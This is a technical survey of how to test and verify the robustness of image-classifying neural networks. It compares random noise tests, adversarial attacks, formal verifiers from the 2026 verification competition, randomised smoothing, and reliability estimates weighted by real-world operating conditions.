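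Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the failure rate in noise to predict the distance to the nearest failure. If 1% of noisy copies of an image fail and the boundary is flat, the nearest failure is $2.33\sigma$ away, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. They measured both quantities for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using PGD to search for the nearest failure. Most images were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it the most, with failures farther away than predicted. Failures were also farther away than predicted for an adversarially trained MNIST network, because training had made it more robust to small chosen perturbations but no better in noise.

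The conversion is therefore least reliable for networks trained to resist attacks, which are the ones an engineer would most want to check. It can also mislead when it uses only one wrong class. In one test with $\sigma = 0.08$, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would then be 0.25 away from the photograph, and an attack aimed at that class found a failure at 0.19. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found a failure at 0.024, where the network classified the image as "indri", a kind of lemur.

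One connection between noise and nearby failures needs no assumption about the boundary. If a share $\mu$ of noisy copies fail, and $\mu$ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of all the noisy copies lie within

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of a failure. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a failure rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23, although the noise itself has moved each CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5. The guarantee applies to the noisy copies and not to the original image. That is still relevant to a system with a noisy camera, since noisy images are what it receives.

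Ford and colleagues also tested several defences with Gaussian noise, all of which other researchers had already shown to rely on gradient masking. None was more accurate in noise than an undefended network. A noise test can therefore cast doubt on a defence with little computation, but it can't confirm that a defence works. The ResNet-18 trained on random noise would pass such a test easily, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero.

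### From one random draw to many

A random test can also search for the worst case if it makes enough draws. If a share $p$ of perturbations fail, the chance that $k$ independent draws find at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If an image counts as correct only when it survives all $k$ draws, the expected accuracy on $N$ test images is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)^k.$$

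When $k = 1$, $A_k$ is average probabilistic robustness. As $k$ grows, every image with a positive failure probability eventually fails a draw. For a finite set such as the 49 shifts, $A_k$ therefore approaches worst-case accuracy, provided every shift can be drawn. Getting close to the worst case can take an impractical number of draws, however. For the flat boundary above, ten draws have only a $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ probability of finding a failure, and a 50% chance of finding one requires more than 45 million draws.

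Ten random draws work much better on rotations and shifts. In the tests by Engstrom and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61% with one draw to 20% with ten. These movements have only three parameters, so the ones that cause failures fill a large part of the set. If 40% of movements fail on an image, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of ten draws will fail.

If every image had the same 39% chance of failure, only $0.61^{10}$, or 0.7%, would stay correct across ten draws, far fewer than the 20% that did. Some images must therefore fail much less often than average, and others much more often.

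Because of these differences, an average failure rate gives only an upper limit on what repeated draws will find. The ordinary ResNet-18 failed on 2.36% of noisy copies in PRBench, so ten draws per image would be expected to find failures on at most

$$1 - 0.9764^{10} \approx 21\%$$

of the images that it first classified correctly. AutoAttack found failures on all of them.

### Chance faults and chosen faults

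Researchers who favour the probabilistic measure argue that most disturbances are accidental and that many applications can accept a small risk. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply this argument to hospitals, where a scanner is more likely to be out of focus or worn than under attack. They tested a ResNet-18 that sorts images of bowel tissue into nine classes with 90.68% accuracy. Its probabilistic robustness was 77% under changes in colour saturation, 66% under defocus and 40% under motion blur.

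These figures are a reason to measure accidental disturbances, since an attack on individual pixels would not have revealed that motion blur was the main weakness. But to combine the three results into one failure rate, a hospital would need to know how often and how severely each disturbance occurs.

The main objection to the probabilistic measure is that attackers choose their perturbations. Ford and colleagues add that errors on inputs with random noise are enough to show that a network is insecure. But a network that makes almost no such errors can still fail under every attack. If 1% of random perturbations make the network misclassify an image, even an attacker who knows nothing about the network has a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 tries.

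Engstrom and colleagues argue that worst-case robustness matters even without an attacker, because a few random tries are enough to find a failing rotation or shift. This is convincing for rotations and shifts, because a badly mounted camera could often produce the worst case by accident. The argument is much weaker for pixel noise, because a perturbation that turns up once in 67 million draws may be an acceptable risk for a machine that sorts fruit.

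Random tests also depend on an assumed noise distribution, which is a problem even without an attacker. Researchers usually assume uniform or Gaussian noise, choices that *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* describes as illustrative. The engineer is supposed to replace them with a distribution justified by evidence from the application, but often has no such evidence.

### Searching for an unfavourable distribution

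The paper's response is to consider a whole family $\mathcal{D}$ of distributions and report the lowest robustness that any of them gives:

$$R(x) = \inf_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \big(1 - p_D(x)\big),$$

where $p_D(x)$ is the failure probability under distribution $D$. If the family contains only uniform noise, this is ordinary probabilistic robustness. If it contains every distribution on the pixel ball, one of them produces the worst perturbation every time, and averaging $R(x)$ over the images gives worst-case accuracy. Any other family that includes uniform noise gives a result between the two.

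In practice, the method searches among mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions. A small auxiliary network sets the centre, spread and weight of each. The program draws a coarse pattern from the mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and limits it to the ball. Training adjusts the auxiliary network to lower the classifier's margins on the training images, while the classifier stays fixed. The program then draws new perturbations for the test images and counts the failures.

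The table shows the percentage of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's correct answers that stayed correct at three radii. The learned distributions differ in what information the auxiliary network could use.

| Perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned, the same for all images | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned, using the correct class | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
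| Learned, using the image | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
| Learned, using both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| PGD attack | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

At the largest radius, changing the distribution lowers the result from 97% to 65%, so an engineer who assumes uniform noise without evidence could be far too optimistic. Even 65% may be too high for this family of distributions. An auxiliary network that uses both the class and the image could in principle ignore the image and copy the distribution that uses only the class, so a perfect search would have brought the "both" row down to 64.88% or lower at this radius. The actual search left it more than 11 points above that.

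These results do not support the paper's claim that stronger dependence consistently gives lower estimates. The estimates are only upper bounds on robustness under the least favourable distribution in the family, so it is risky to treat them as conservative.

The quality of the search also affects comparisons between networks. At a radius of 16/255, ResNet-18 scored higher than ResNet-50 under uniform noise (97.2% against 94.9%) but lower under learned noise (76.3% against 86.8%). In these tests, the auxiliary network used image features computed by the classifier under test. When it used ResNet-18's features for both classifiers, ResNet-50's score fell to 80.1%, so much of its apparent advantage came from a weaker search.

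The method partly answers the objection about invented distributions, because the engineer no longer has to settle on one. But the engineer must still choose the family of distributions, and the method does not ensure that a real camera could produce the patterns it learns. It is most useful for checking how much a result depends on assuming uniform noise.

### Training for one measure or both

Zhang and colleagues found in PRBench that adversarial training generally improves both measures, so an engineer may not have to choose between them. Adversarial training also gave higher probabilistic robustness than most methods designed for that purpose, and the researchers cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods.

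Adversarial training lowers ResNet-18's accuracy on undisturbed images by 11 points and makes training take about ten times as long. Zhang and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy by training on the perturbations that most change the network's output probabilities, instead of those that most increase the loss for the correct class. Their network was 87.55% accurate on undisturbed images and 44.77% accurate under AutoAttack.

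PRBench's noise scores hide part of the cost because they leave out images that the network gets wrong without any noise. One paper that Zhang and colleagues quote in support of this choice says that the robustness of such an image should be zero, which is a reason to count it as a failure instead. Multiplying each noise score by the network's ordinary accuracy does this, and gives these percentages of the whole test set:

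| Size of uniform noise | Ordinary training | Trained on uniform noise | Trained on Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 83.5 |
| 0.08 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 89.8 | 82.1 |
| 0.12 | 44.6 | 66.4 | 79.6 | 79.5 |

At the smallest noise level, the adversarially trained network now comes last, nine points behind the ordinary one. At the largest, it does far better than the ordinary network, but training on Gaussian noise does equally well there and better at the other two levels. An engineer who expects only noise of this kind would therefore do better to train on Gaussian noise. Adversarial training is worthwhile if the noise could be much stronger than expected or if attacks are possible, since the networks trained on uniform noise had zero accuracy under AutoAttack.

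*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from 2026, tries to improve on adversarial training for random noise. It finds perturbed training images by combining gradient steps with random noise, then gives less weight to those with the highest loss. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the results in percent were:

| Training | No perturbation | Noise of size 0.1 | Noise of size 0.2 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
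| Ordinary | 93.75 | 49.82 | 16.36 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.00 | 95.26 | 77.03 | 45.80 |
| Probabilistic, without weights | 82.96 | 94.86 | 79.81 | 32.15 |
| Probabilistic, with weights | 82.44 | 95.53 | 80.62 | 32.53 |

Compared with adversarial training, the full method gains 0.3 points at the smaller noise level and 3.6 at the larger one, but loses 13 points under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a larger network gains eight points at the larger noise level and loses seven under attack. Once a network has had adversarial training, making it more accurate under random noise can therefore lower its worst-case accuracy.

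The different method of finding perturbations probably accounts for most of the change in results, although the paper attributes the gains to the weights, which are meant to stop training from concentrating on extreme cases. In the CIFAR-10 results, training without the weights already produced most of the gain at the larger noise level and all of the decline under attack. The weights are also nearly equal. In the paper's example setting, a training image with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero.

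## Testing compared with formal verification

Attacks and random tests run a network on one input at a time. A verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. If these bounds show that the margin stays above zero throughout the set, no input in the set causes a failure.

### A proof for a toy network

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two ReLU nodes, whose margin is

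$$m(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Only one node can be active at a time, so the margin is lowest at the two ends of the range, where it is 0.5. The network never fails, but a verifier has to prove this without trying infinitely many values of $x$.

The simplest method uses interval bounds. Each node outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This lower bound is negative, so the method can't prove that the network is robust. It doesn't show that the network fails either, because the margin equals −0.5 only if both nodes output 1, and no value of $x$ makes that happen. The method doesn't account for this because it bounds each node separately.

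Splitting the range at zero makes the proof succeed. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second node outputs 0, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The same bound holds for the other half with the nodes swapped, so the network never fails.

A test with 3,000 uniform random draws would also find no failures, and its lowest margin would be about 0.5003. But it would establish only that the failure probability is below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If a different network failed on a stretch of the range 0.0002 wide, 3,000 draws would miss that stretch 74% of the time. The random test has the advantage of needing only the network's outputs, while the proof needs the weights.

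### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Modern verifiers keep track of how nodes depend on the input by using straight lines instead of fixed intervals. If a node's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ below zero and $u$ above it, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the toy network, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ for the first node and $(1-x)/2$ for the second. They add up to 1 for every $x$, so the margin is at least 0.5, and no split is needed. Bound propagation carries lines like these through every layer to get a limit on the final margin.

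The choice of $\alpha$ can decide whether the proof succeeds. Suppose the margin is $0.2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$, whose true minimum is 0.2. With $\alpha$ at 0 or 1, the lower limit is −0.3 and the proof fails. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the $x$ terms cancel, the limit is exactly 0.2 and the proof succeeds. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, uses gradients to search for good slopes, as an attack uses them to search for a bad image. A poor attack makes a network look more robust than it is, whereas a poor slope search may leave the question open but cannot produce a false proof, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit.

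In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up from layer to layer. The verifier then uses branch and bound:

1. Run an attack such as PGD. If it finds a failure, report a counterexample.
2. Calculate a lower limit on the margin over the whole set. If it is positive, report a proof.
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU node that could be active or inactive, and treat the two possibilities as separate cases.
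4. Recalculate the limit for each case, discard the cases with a positive limit, and split the others again.
5. Stop when no cases remain, when a failure turns up, or when time runs out.

Running out of time leaves the question undecided. This can easily happen, because 20 rounds of splitting can produce more than a million cases.

Ladner and colleagues report results for a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs PGD and bound propagation but never splits. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues introduced, it proved 54 of 186 properties. The best tools, which do split, proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

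### Where proof is feasible in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 cases, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. On a machine with one 24-gigabyte graphics processor, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. However, almost a third of the cases concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Its results on some of the other benchmarks were:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Time limit | Proved | Failures found | Solved |
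|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
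| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min (average) | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every VGG-16 case, but some of those cases allow changes to only one pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet 77 of their 200 cases stayed undecided at a radius of 1/255, partly because attention uses more complicated functions than ReLU. No tool produced a proof for any of the traffic-sign networks.

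These percentages are not estimates of robust accuracy, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose difficult cases. For the transformers, they removed images that basic bound propagation could verify and images on which PGD with 1,000 restarts found a failure.

That selection also makes false proofs hard to notice. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than any other tool. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. But the organisers penalised it for ten answers on other benchmarks, and according to its description, the transformer benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. The extra 77 proofs are weak evidence until another tool confirms them. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

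Another benchmark uses networks deliberately built with failures that PGD has trouble finding. SuperSimple, whose only search is PGD, found no failures in the benchmark's 60 cases, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Because of this design, the result is weak evidence of how often PGD misses failures in ordinary networks, but it confirms that an attack can miss failures in most of the cases in a test.

The competition also included SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling. It spreads samples evenly over the input set, improves the most promising ones by optimisation, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. The organisers accepted 204 of these reports, all but one for networks with two to five inputs. They penalised the tool twice, both times on a benchmark where other tools found 12 failures and SobolBox found ten. Thorough sampling can therefore agree closely with proof when a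 network has only a few inputs, but the results give no reason to expect this for images.

Building a verifier has become easier. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months using Claude Code, a coding agent, and it finished as runner-up, solving 3,108 cases without a penalised answer.

### Bracketing worst-case accuracy

Let $V$ be the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof, $W$ the worst-case accuracy and $A$ the accuracy under attack. Then

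$$V \le W \le A.$$

The gap between the two limits is the share of images for which the verifier finds neither a proof nor a failure, so it is small when the verifier decides most images. Ladner and colleagues give the figures for several networks trained to make proofs easier. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

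| Network and radius | No perturbation | Proved | Undecided | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04 to 72.62 |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28 to 74.61 |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49 to 36.83 |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60 to 35.92 |

At the smaller radius, the standard network's proved accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But the wide network could still have the higher worst-case accuracy, because the verifier left more than twice as many images undecided for that network. An engineer who compared only the proved figures might choose the network that is easier to verify rather than the more robust one. Longer runs could settle the question, but the undecided images alone already took about 35 days of computing across these four networks and two for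 TinyImageNet.

At a radius of 8/255, the limits are only about 1.3 points apart, but the accuracy is low. The leading network on RobustBench scores 73.71% under attack at the same radius. Its worst-case accuracy could be as low as 36.83% only if the attacks missed failures on half of the images it classified correctly under attack. The RobustBench network is therefore probably much more robust, although nobody has proved it.

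Webb and colleagues compared formal verification with multi-level splitting, their method for estimating rare failures, on 50 MNIST images. They trained a small convolutional network normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), then for another 100 with a method by Wong and Kolter. This method encloses all the outputs that perturbations could cause in a simpler shape and reduces the worst loss inside it. If every point in that shape gives the correct answer, the image is certified as robust.

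The share of images with certificates is a lower limit on the share that are robust, and the share on which splitting finds no failure is an upper limit, because any failure it finds is real. Certificates were available only for a radius of 0.1, and only from the 32nd epoch of robust training. In earlier epochs, and at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, the calculation ran out of graphics memory. Splitting worked in all these cases. It showed that the network was already mostly robust at 0.1 before robust training began, and that robustness at 0.3 started to decline after about 20 epochs of robust training.

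Webb and colleagues say that lowering the cut-off probability can make their upper limit as tight as desired, but this holds only if the random moves can reach the failures. With 50 images, the choice of images alone could shift either share by up to about 14 percentage points. The comparison is good evidence that splitting needs less memory than this kind of proof, but weaker evidence about how close the two limits are.

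### Proofs for shifts and rotations

Testing every whole-pixel shift already amounts to a proof, so verifiers matter mainly for fractional shifts and rotations. The difficulty is the one in the toy network. Suppose two neighbouring pixels come from a striped image, with black as 0 and white as 1. As the image moves by a fraction $t$ of a pixel, interpolation changes one from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 0:

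$$p_1 = t, \qquad p_2 = 1 - t.$$

If the pixel values $p_1$ and $p_2$ always sum to 1, the margin $1.5 - p_1 - p_2$ is always 0.5. But a verifier given only the range 0 to 1 for each pixel must include the case where both are white, which never happens, so its lower bound on the margin is −0.5.

A verifier can handle a shift along one axis by treating $t$ as the input and adding the interpolation to the network as an extra first layer. Each pixel value is a linear function of $t$ between adjacent whole-pixel positions, so ordinary bound propagation handles this layer exactly. Under rotation, pixel values vary nonlinearly with the angle. DeepG, a verifier for geometric changes, bounds each value above and below by linear functions of the angle and the shifts, then passes these bounds to a standard verifier. Dividing the range of angles into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes more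 computation.

The competition's MetaRoom benchmark uses the cruder approach. For images of indoor objects, it records the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches as the camera moves slightly. The verifier must then check every combination of values within those limits. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases and found failures in six, for networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. The camera movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, whereas Engstrom and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30 degrees. The six failures may also involve combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces, so someone would need to compare them with real views before counting them as failures under camera movement.

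Another benchmark attaches the classifier under test to a network that generates distorted images, in this case sheared handwritten digits. Several tools settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding failures in the other eight. The proofs cover the distortions the generator can produce, which may not include every real distortion.

### Randomised smoothing

Random testing of an ordinary network cannot rule out rare failures. Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that random sampling can provide a worst-case guarantee. The smoothed classifier runs the original network on many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added, and returns the most common answer.

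Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing that answer. Suppose the original network gives the correct class on at least a share $p$ of noisy copies, and the attacker moves the image by a straight-line distance $r$. Among all networks consistent with $p$, the one that loses most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. Its share of correct answers after the move is

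$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The smoothed answer is safe as long as this is above one half, which gives the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $p = 99\%$, the radius is $2.33\sigma$. Ford and colleagues used the same number to predict the distance to the nearest failure of an ordinary network, but that prediction could be wrong if the boundary was curved. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius is guaranteed whatever the boundary's shape.

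Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the engineer uses a lower confidence bound. The best possible result is that all $n$ draws give the same class. At 99.9% confidence, the zero-failure formula then gives

$$p = 0.001^{1/n}.$$

For 100,000 draws, $p$ is 0.999931 and the radius is $3.81\sigma$. This is the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify, even for a network that gives the same answer to every possible image. Reaching $4\sigma$ would take about 218,000 draws, and $5\sigma$ about 24 million.

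More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results for ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Certified radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without perturbation | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Correct with certificate | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Noise $\sigma$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

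These radii measure straight-line distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel value completely or 1,000 values by eight of the 255 brightness steps each. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 allows all of them to change at once by only about a third of a step. To cover every change within the usual limit of 8/255 per value, the radius would have to be about 12.

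The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. The smoothed classifier takes more computation, because every answer needs many runs, and it sometimes gives no answer. With 100 runs per photograph, it took 0.15 seconds and gave no answer 12% of the time, compared with 1% for 10,000 runs. An attacker could make this happen much more often, even within the certified radius, by bringing the two most common classes close to a tie. A car that uses such a classifier therefore needs a safe response when it gets no answer.

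TSS, a later system, applies the same idea to movement by randomising its parameters, such as the angle, instead of the pixels. If two successive shifts always equalled one combined shift, the formula for $R$ would carry over directly, and random shifts with a standard deviation of two pixels could certify shifts of up to 7.6 pixels. Interpolation breaks this rule, because two half-pixel shifts blur an image while one whole-pixel shift doesn't. For rotations, TSS therefore also has to bound the interpolation error.

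### Sampling where the proof stops

Proof and sampling can also divide the work on an unchanged network. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, want to show that two similar inputs from real use will nearly always get similar outputs. In symbols, for inputs $x$ and $x'$ drawn from a distribution $D$,

$$\Pr\big(\|f(x')-f(x)\| \le k\,\|x'-x\| \;\big|\; \|x'-x\| \le \delta\big) \ge 1-\rho.$$

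Here $f$ is the network, $k$ limits how fast its output may change, $\delta$ sets how close the inputs must be, and $\rho$ is the share of violations the engineer will tolerate.

The algorithm places two copies of the network side by side, so that one input to the pair represents both $x$ and $x'$. It then works backwards from the forbidden outputs using abstract interpretation, which calculates with regions of values instead of single values. This gives a set of regions containing every violation and some harmless inputs. The algorithm then uses importance sampling inside those regions to estimate how much of them is in violation.

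Combining proof with sampling can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose the proof shows that inputs carrying 99% of the probability have no violations and leaves the other 1% undecided. If 3,000 draws from the undecided part contain no violation, the probability of a violation there is below 0.1%, and the overall probability is below 0.001%. Plain sampling would need about 300,000 draws without a violation for the same bound. The proof also rules out failures outside the sampled regions, which importance sampling alone cannot do.

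Mangal and colleagues published their algorithm before they had finished implementing it, and reported no experiments. It compares an estimate with $\rho$ without calculating a confidence bound, so a network slightly over the limit could pass by chance. For images, the regions in doubt might cover nearly all inputs, so the algorithm would rely almost entirely on sampling. The property concerns how quickly the output changes, so a network that is consistently wrong can satisfy it.

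### What a proof leaves open

A proof of robustness for one set of perturbations does not cover a slightly larger radius or a different kind of change. It also assumes that the original label stays correct for every perturbed input. If a perturbation turns a 3 into an 8, a proof that the network still answers "3" shows that the network misclassifies that input.

Most proofs for image classifiers cover only the surroundings of particular test images. Apart from errors in the verifier, the proved accuracy of 66.04% is exact for its 10,000 images, but as an estimate for new images from the same source it has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Random tests have the same limitation. Proofs can avoid this limitation when a network has few inputs. In one of the competition's benchmarks, tools must determine whether a safety condition for a controller holds in every state within fixed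 limits, where each state is described by two to six numbers. The best tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding violations in the other six.

The network in the proof may also differ slightly from the one that runs. Many verifiers use exact arithmetic in their proofs, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds every result, so the order of operations matters. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add up a layer's values in different orders, so a margin very close to zero can be positive on one machine and negative on another. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

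The 2026 competition changed its rules because of this problem. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both right under the rules. Now a counterexample's input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

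## What the tests say about failures in use

A robustness test covers one version of a network, a collection of images and a set of perturbations. To predict how often the network will fail in use, an engineer has to extend the result to images outside the test, to the perturbations that occur in use, and to conditions that may change after the test. Suppose a network that reads road signs fails on 2% of test images shifted by three pixels. Its failure rate on the road could be different if the test photographs came from sunny California and the cars drive in Norway, or if the camera mount usually shifts the image by only one pixel.

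The equipment can also differ between training and use. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) point out in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* that lenses, image filters and buffers process a picture before it reaches the network. If these change, a network may fail because it came to depend on some hidden feature of the old equipment.

### Weighting failures by how often conditions occur

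The operational profile is the distribution of inputs that a system meets in actual use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into regions and write the failure rate as

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i,$$

where $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input comes from region $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the network gets such an input wrong. For an imaginary sign reader with three regions, the sum might look like this:

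| Conditions | Share of images | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain or dusk | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Low sun in the lens | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All images | 100% | | 0.38% |

More than half of the failures come from 1% of the images. A test set with equal numbers from each region would give a failure rate of 7.0%, about 18 times too high. In a country where the three regions make up 70%, 25% and 5% of images, the same network would fail on 1.32% of them.

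With 1,000 test images from each region, the standard error of the total is about 0.10 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from clear daylight, because that region's estimate has a weight of 90%. An error in the profile can matter more. If low sun makes up 2% of images instead of 1%, the failure rate rises from 0.38% to 0.58%. Recording how often low sun occurs is therefore at least as useful as testing more pictures of it, and it takes less work, because images used to estimate the profile need no labels.

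Attacks usually don't take into account the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that engineers may then spend their testing budget on failures that hardly ever occur in use, and that fixing these may barely improve reliability.

### Estimating the sum with small regions

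Zhao and colleagues first tried their method on a network that classifies points in a square. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they divided the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004 and assumed that each cell has a single correct label. They estimated the profile from the density of the data points, and each cell's failure rate from points drawn at random within it. If a cell contained no labelled points, they took the network's most common answer there as correct.

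The estimated failure rate was 0.49%, while the network's error on ordinary test points was 1.80%. These figures should be close, because the method assumes that the data points are a random sample from the operational profile. The voting rule may explain part of the gap, because it counts every wrong answer in an empty cell as right if the network is wrong throughout that cell.

The published upper bound of 0.4899% is also suspiciously close to the estimate of 0.4891%. The method's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published bound matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the reported variance. If the reported variance is correct, the bound should be 0.88%.

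Images have far too many cells for this approach. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and dividing the range of each value in half gives about $10^{925}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used another network to compress each image into 16 numbers, divided the space of compressed images into cells, and tested the 23,000 most probable cells. They estimated a failure rate of 23.4%, compared with an ordinary test error of 8.5%.

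The method assumes that real inputs spread evenly through the pixel balls around the sampled images, but real pictures rarely differ by independent noise in every pixel, so 23.4% can't be read as a failure rate for a camera in use. Zhao and colleagues call their solutions for images preliminary and compromised, and give no confidence bounds for them. The formula is sound, but nobody yet has a reliable way to find values for all its terms when the inputs are images.

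### Guarantees beyond the test images

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw a random sample of inputs rather than dividing the input space into cells. The sample is large enough to form an ε-net, a set of points that includes at least one from every region of a certain kind whose probability is at least ε. A separate procedure, called an oracle, then checks whether the network is robust around each sampled point. The sample size needed does not depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the training method.

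The 3/n rule for tests without failures does not depend on the number of pixels. By that rule, 3,000 random images have only a 5% chance of missing one particular region of probability 0.1%. A sample must be larger to include an image from every such region of the chosen kind, but how much larger depends on how complicated the regions can be, not on the size of the image.

The guarantee is approximate because failures can remain in regions less probable than ε. It also depends on the oracle. An adversarial attack can miss failures, which the result then omits, and a verifier may run out of time on large networks. The guarantee applies in use only if the sampled images come from the operational profile.

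*PROSAC* (2025) provides a statistical guarantee for a particular attack. The guarantee limits the chance of declaring a network safe when the attack would succeed on more than a chosen share of all images. In the paper's experiments, vision transformers were generally more robust than ResNets, and large models were more robust than small ones. The paper suggests that such guarantees could satisfy regulators, but a guarantee against one attack is little evidence of how a network will handle a stronger attack or a dirty lens.

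Mu and Lim propose a single number for the whole population, which they call tower robustness. It is average probabilistic robustness, taken over all possible images instead of a test set. To bound it from below, they test whether each image's failure probability is under a tolerance $\kappa$, with an allowed chance of error $\alpha$. If a share $P$ of images pass, the bound is

$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{P-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

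With the default of 10% for both settings, a network that passes on every image gets a bound of only 74%. Smaller settings raise the bound, and the best CIFAR-10 network reached more than 90.6%. An engineer can estimate the same quantity more simply by perturbing each of the 10,000 test images once and calculating the share of correct answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, that share is within 1.4 percentage points of tower robustness at 95% confidence, and this method doesn't require choosing $\kappa$.

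### One failure in a billion

By the 3/n rule, it takes about $3 \times 10^9$ failure-free tests to show that the probability of failure is below $10^{-9}$ per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to respond. If the limit is $10^{-9}$ per hour, the test takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one system running day and night. A fleet of 1,000 such systems would need about 342 years. A single failure would raise the requirement from 3 billion to 4.7 billion hours.

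A camera that takes 30 images a second produces three billion images in a little over three years. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the images provide far fewer than three billion independent tests.

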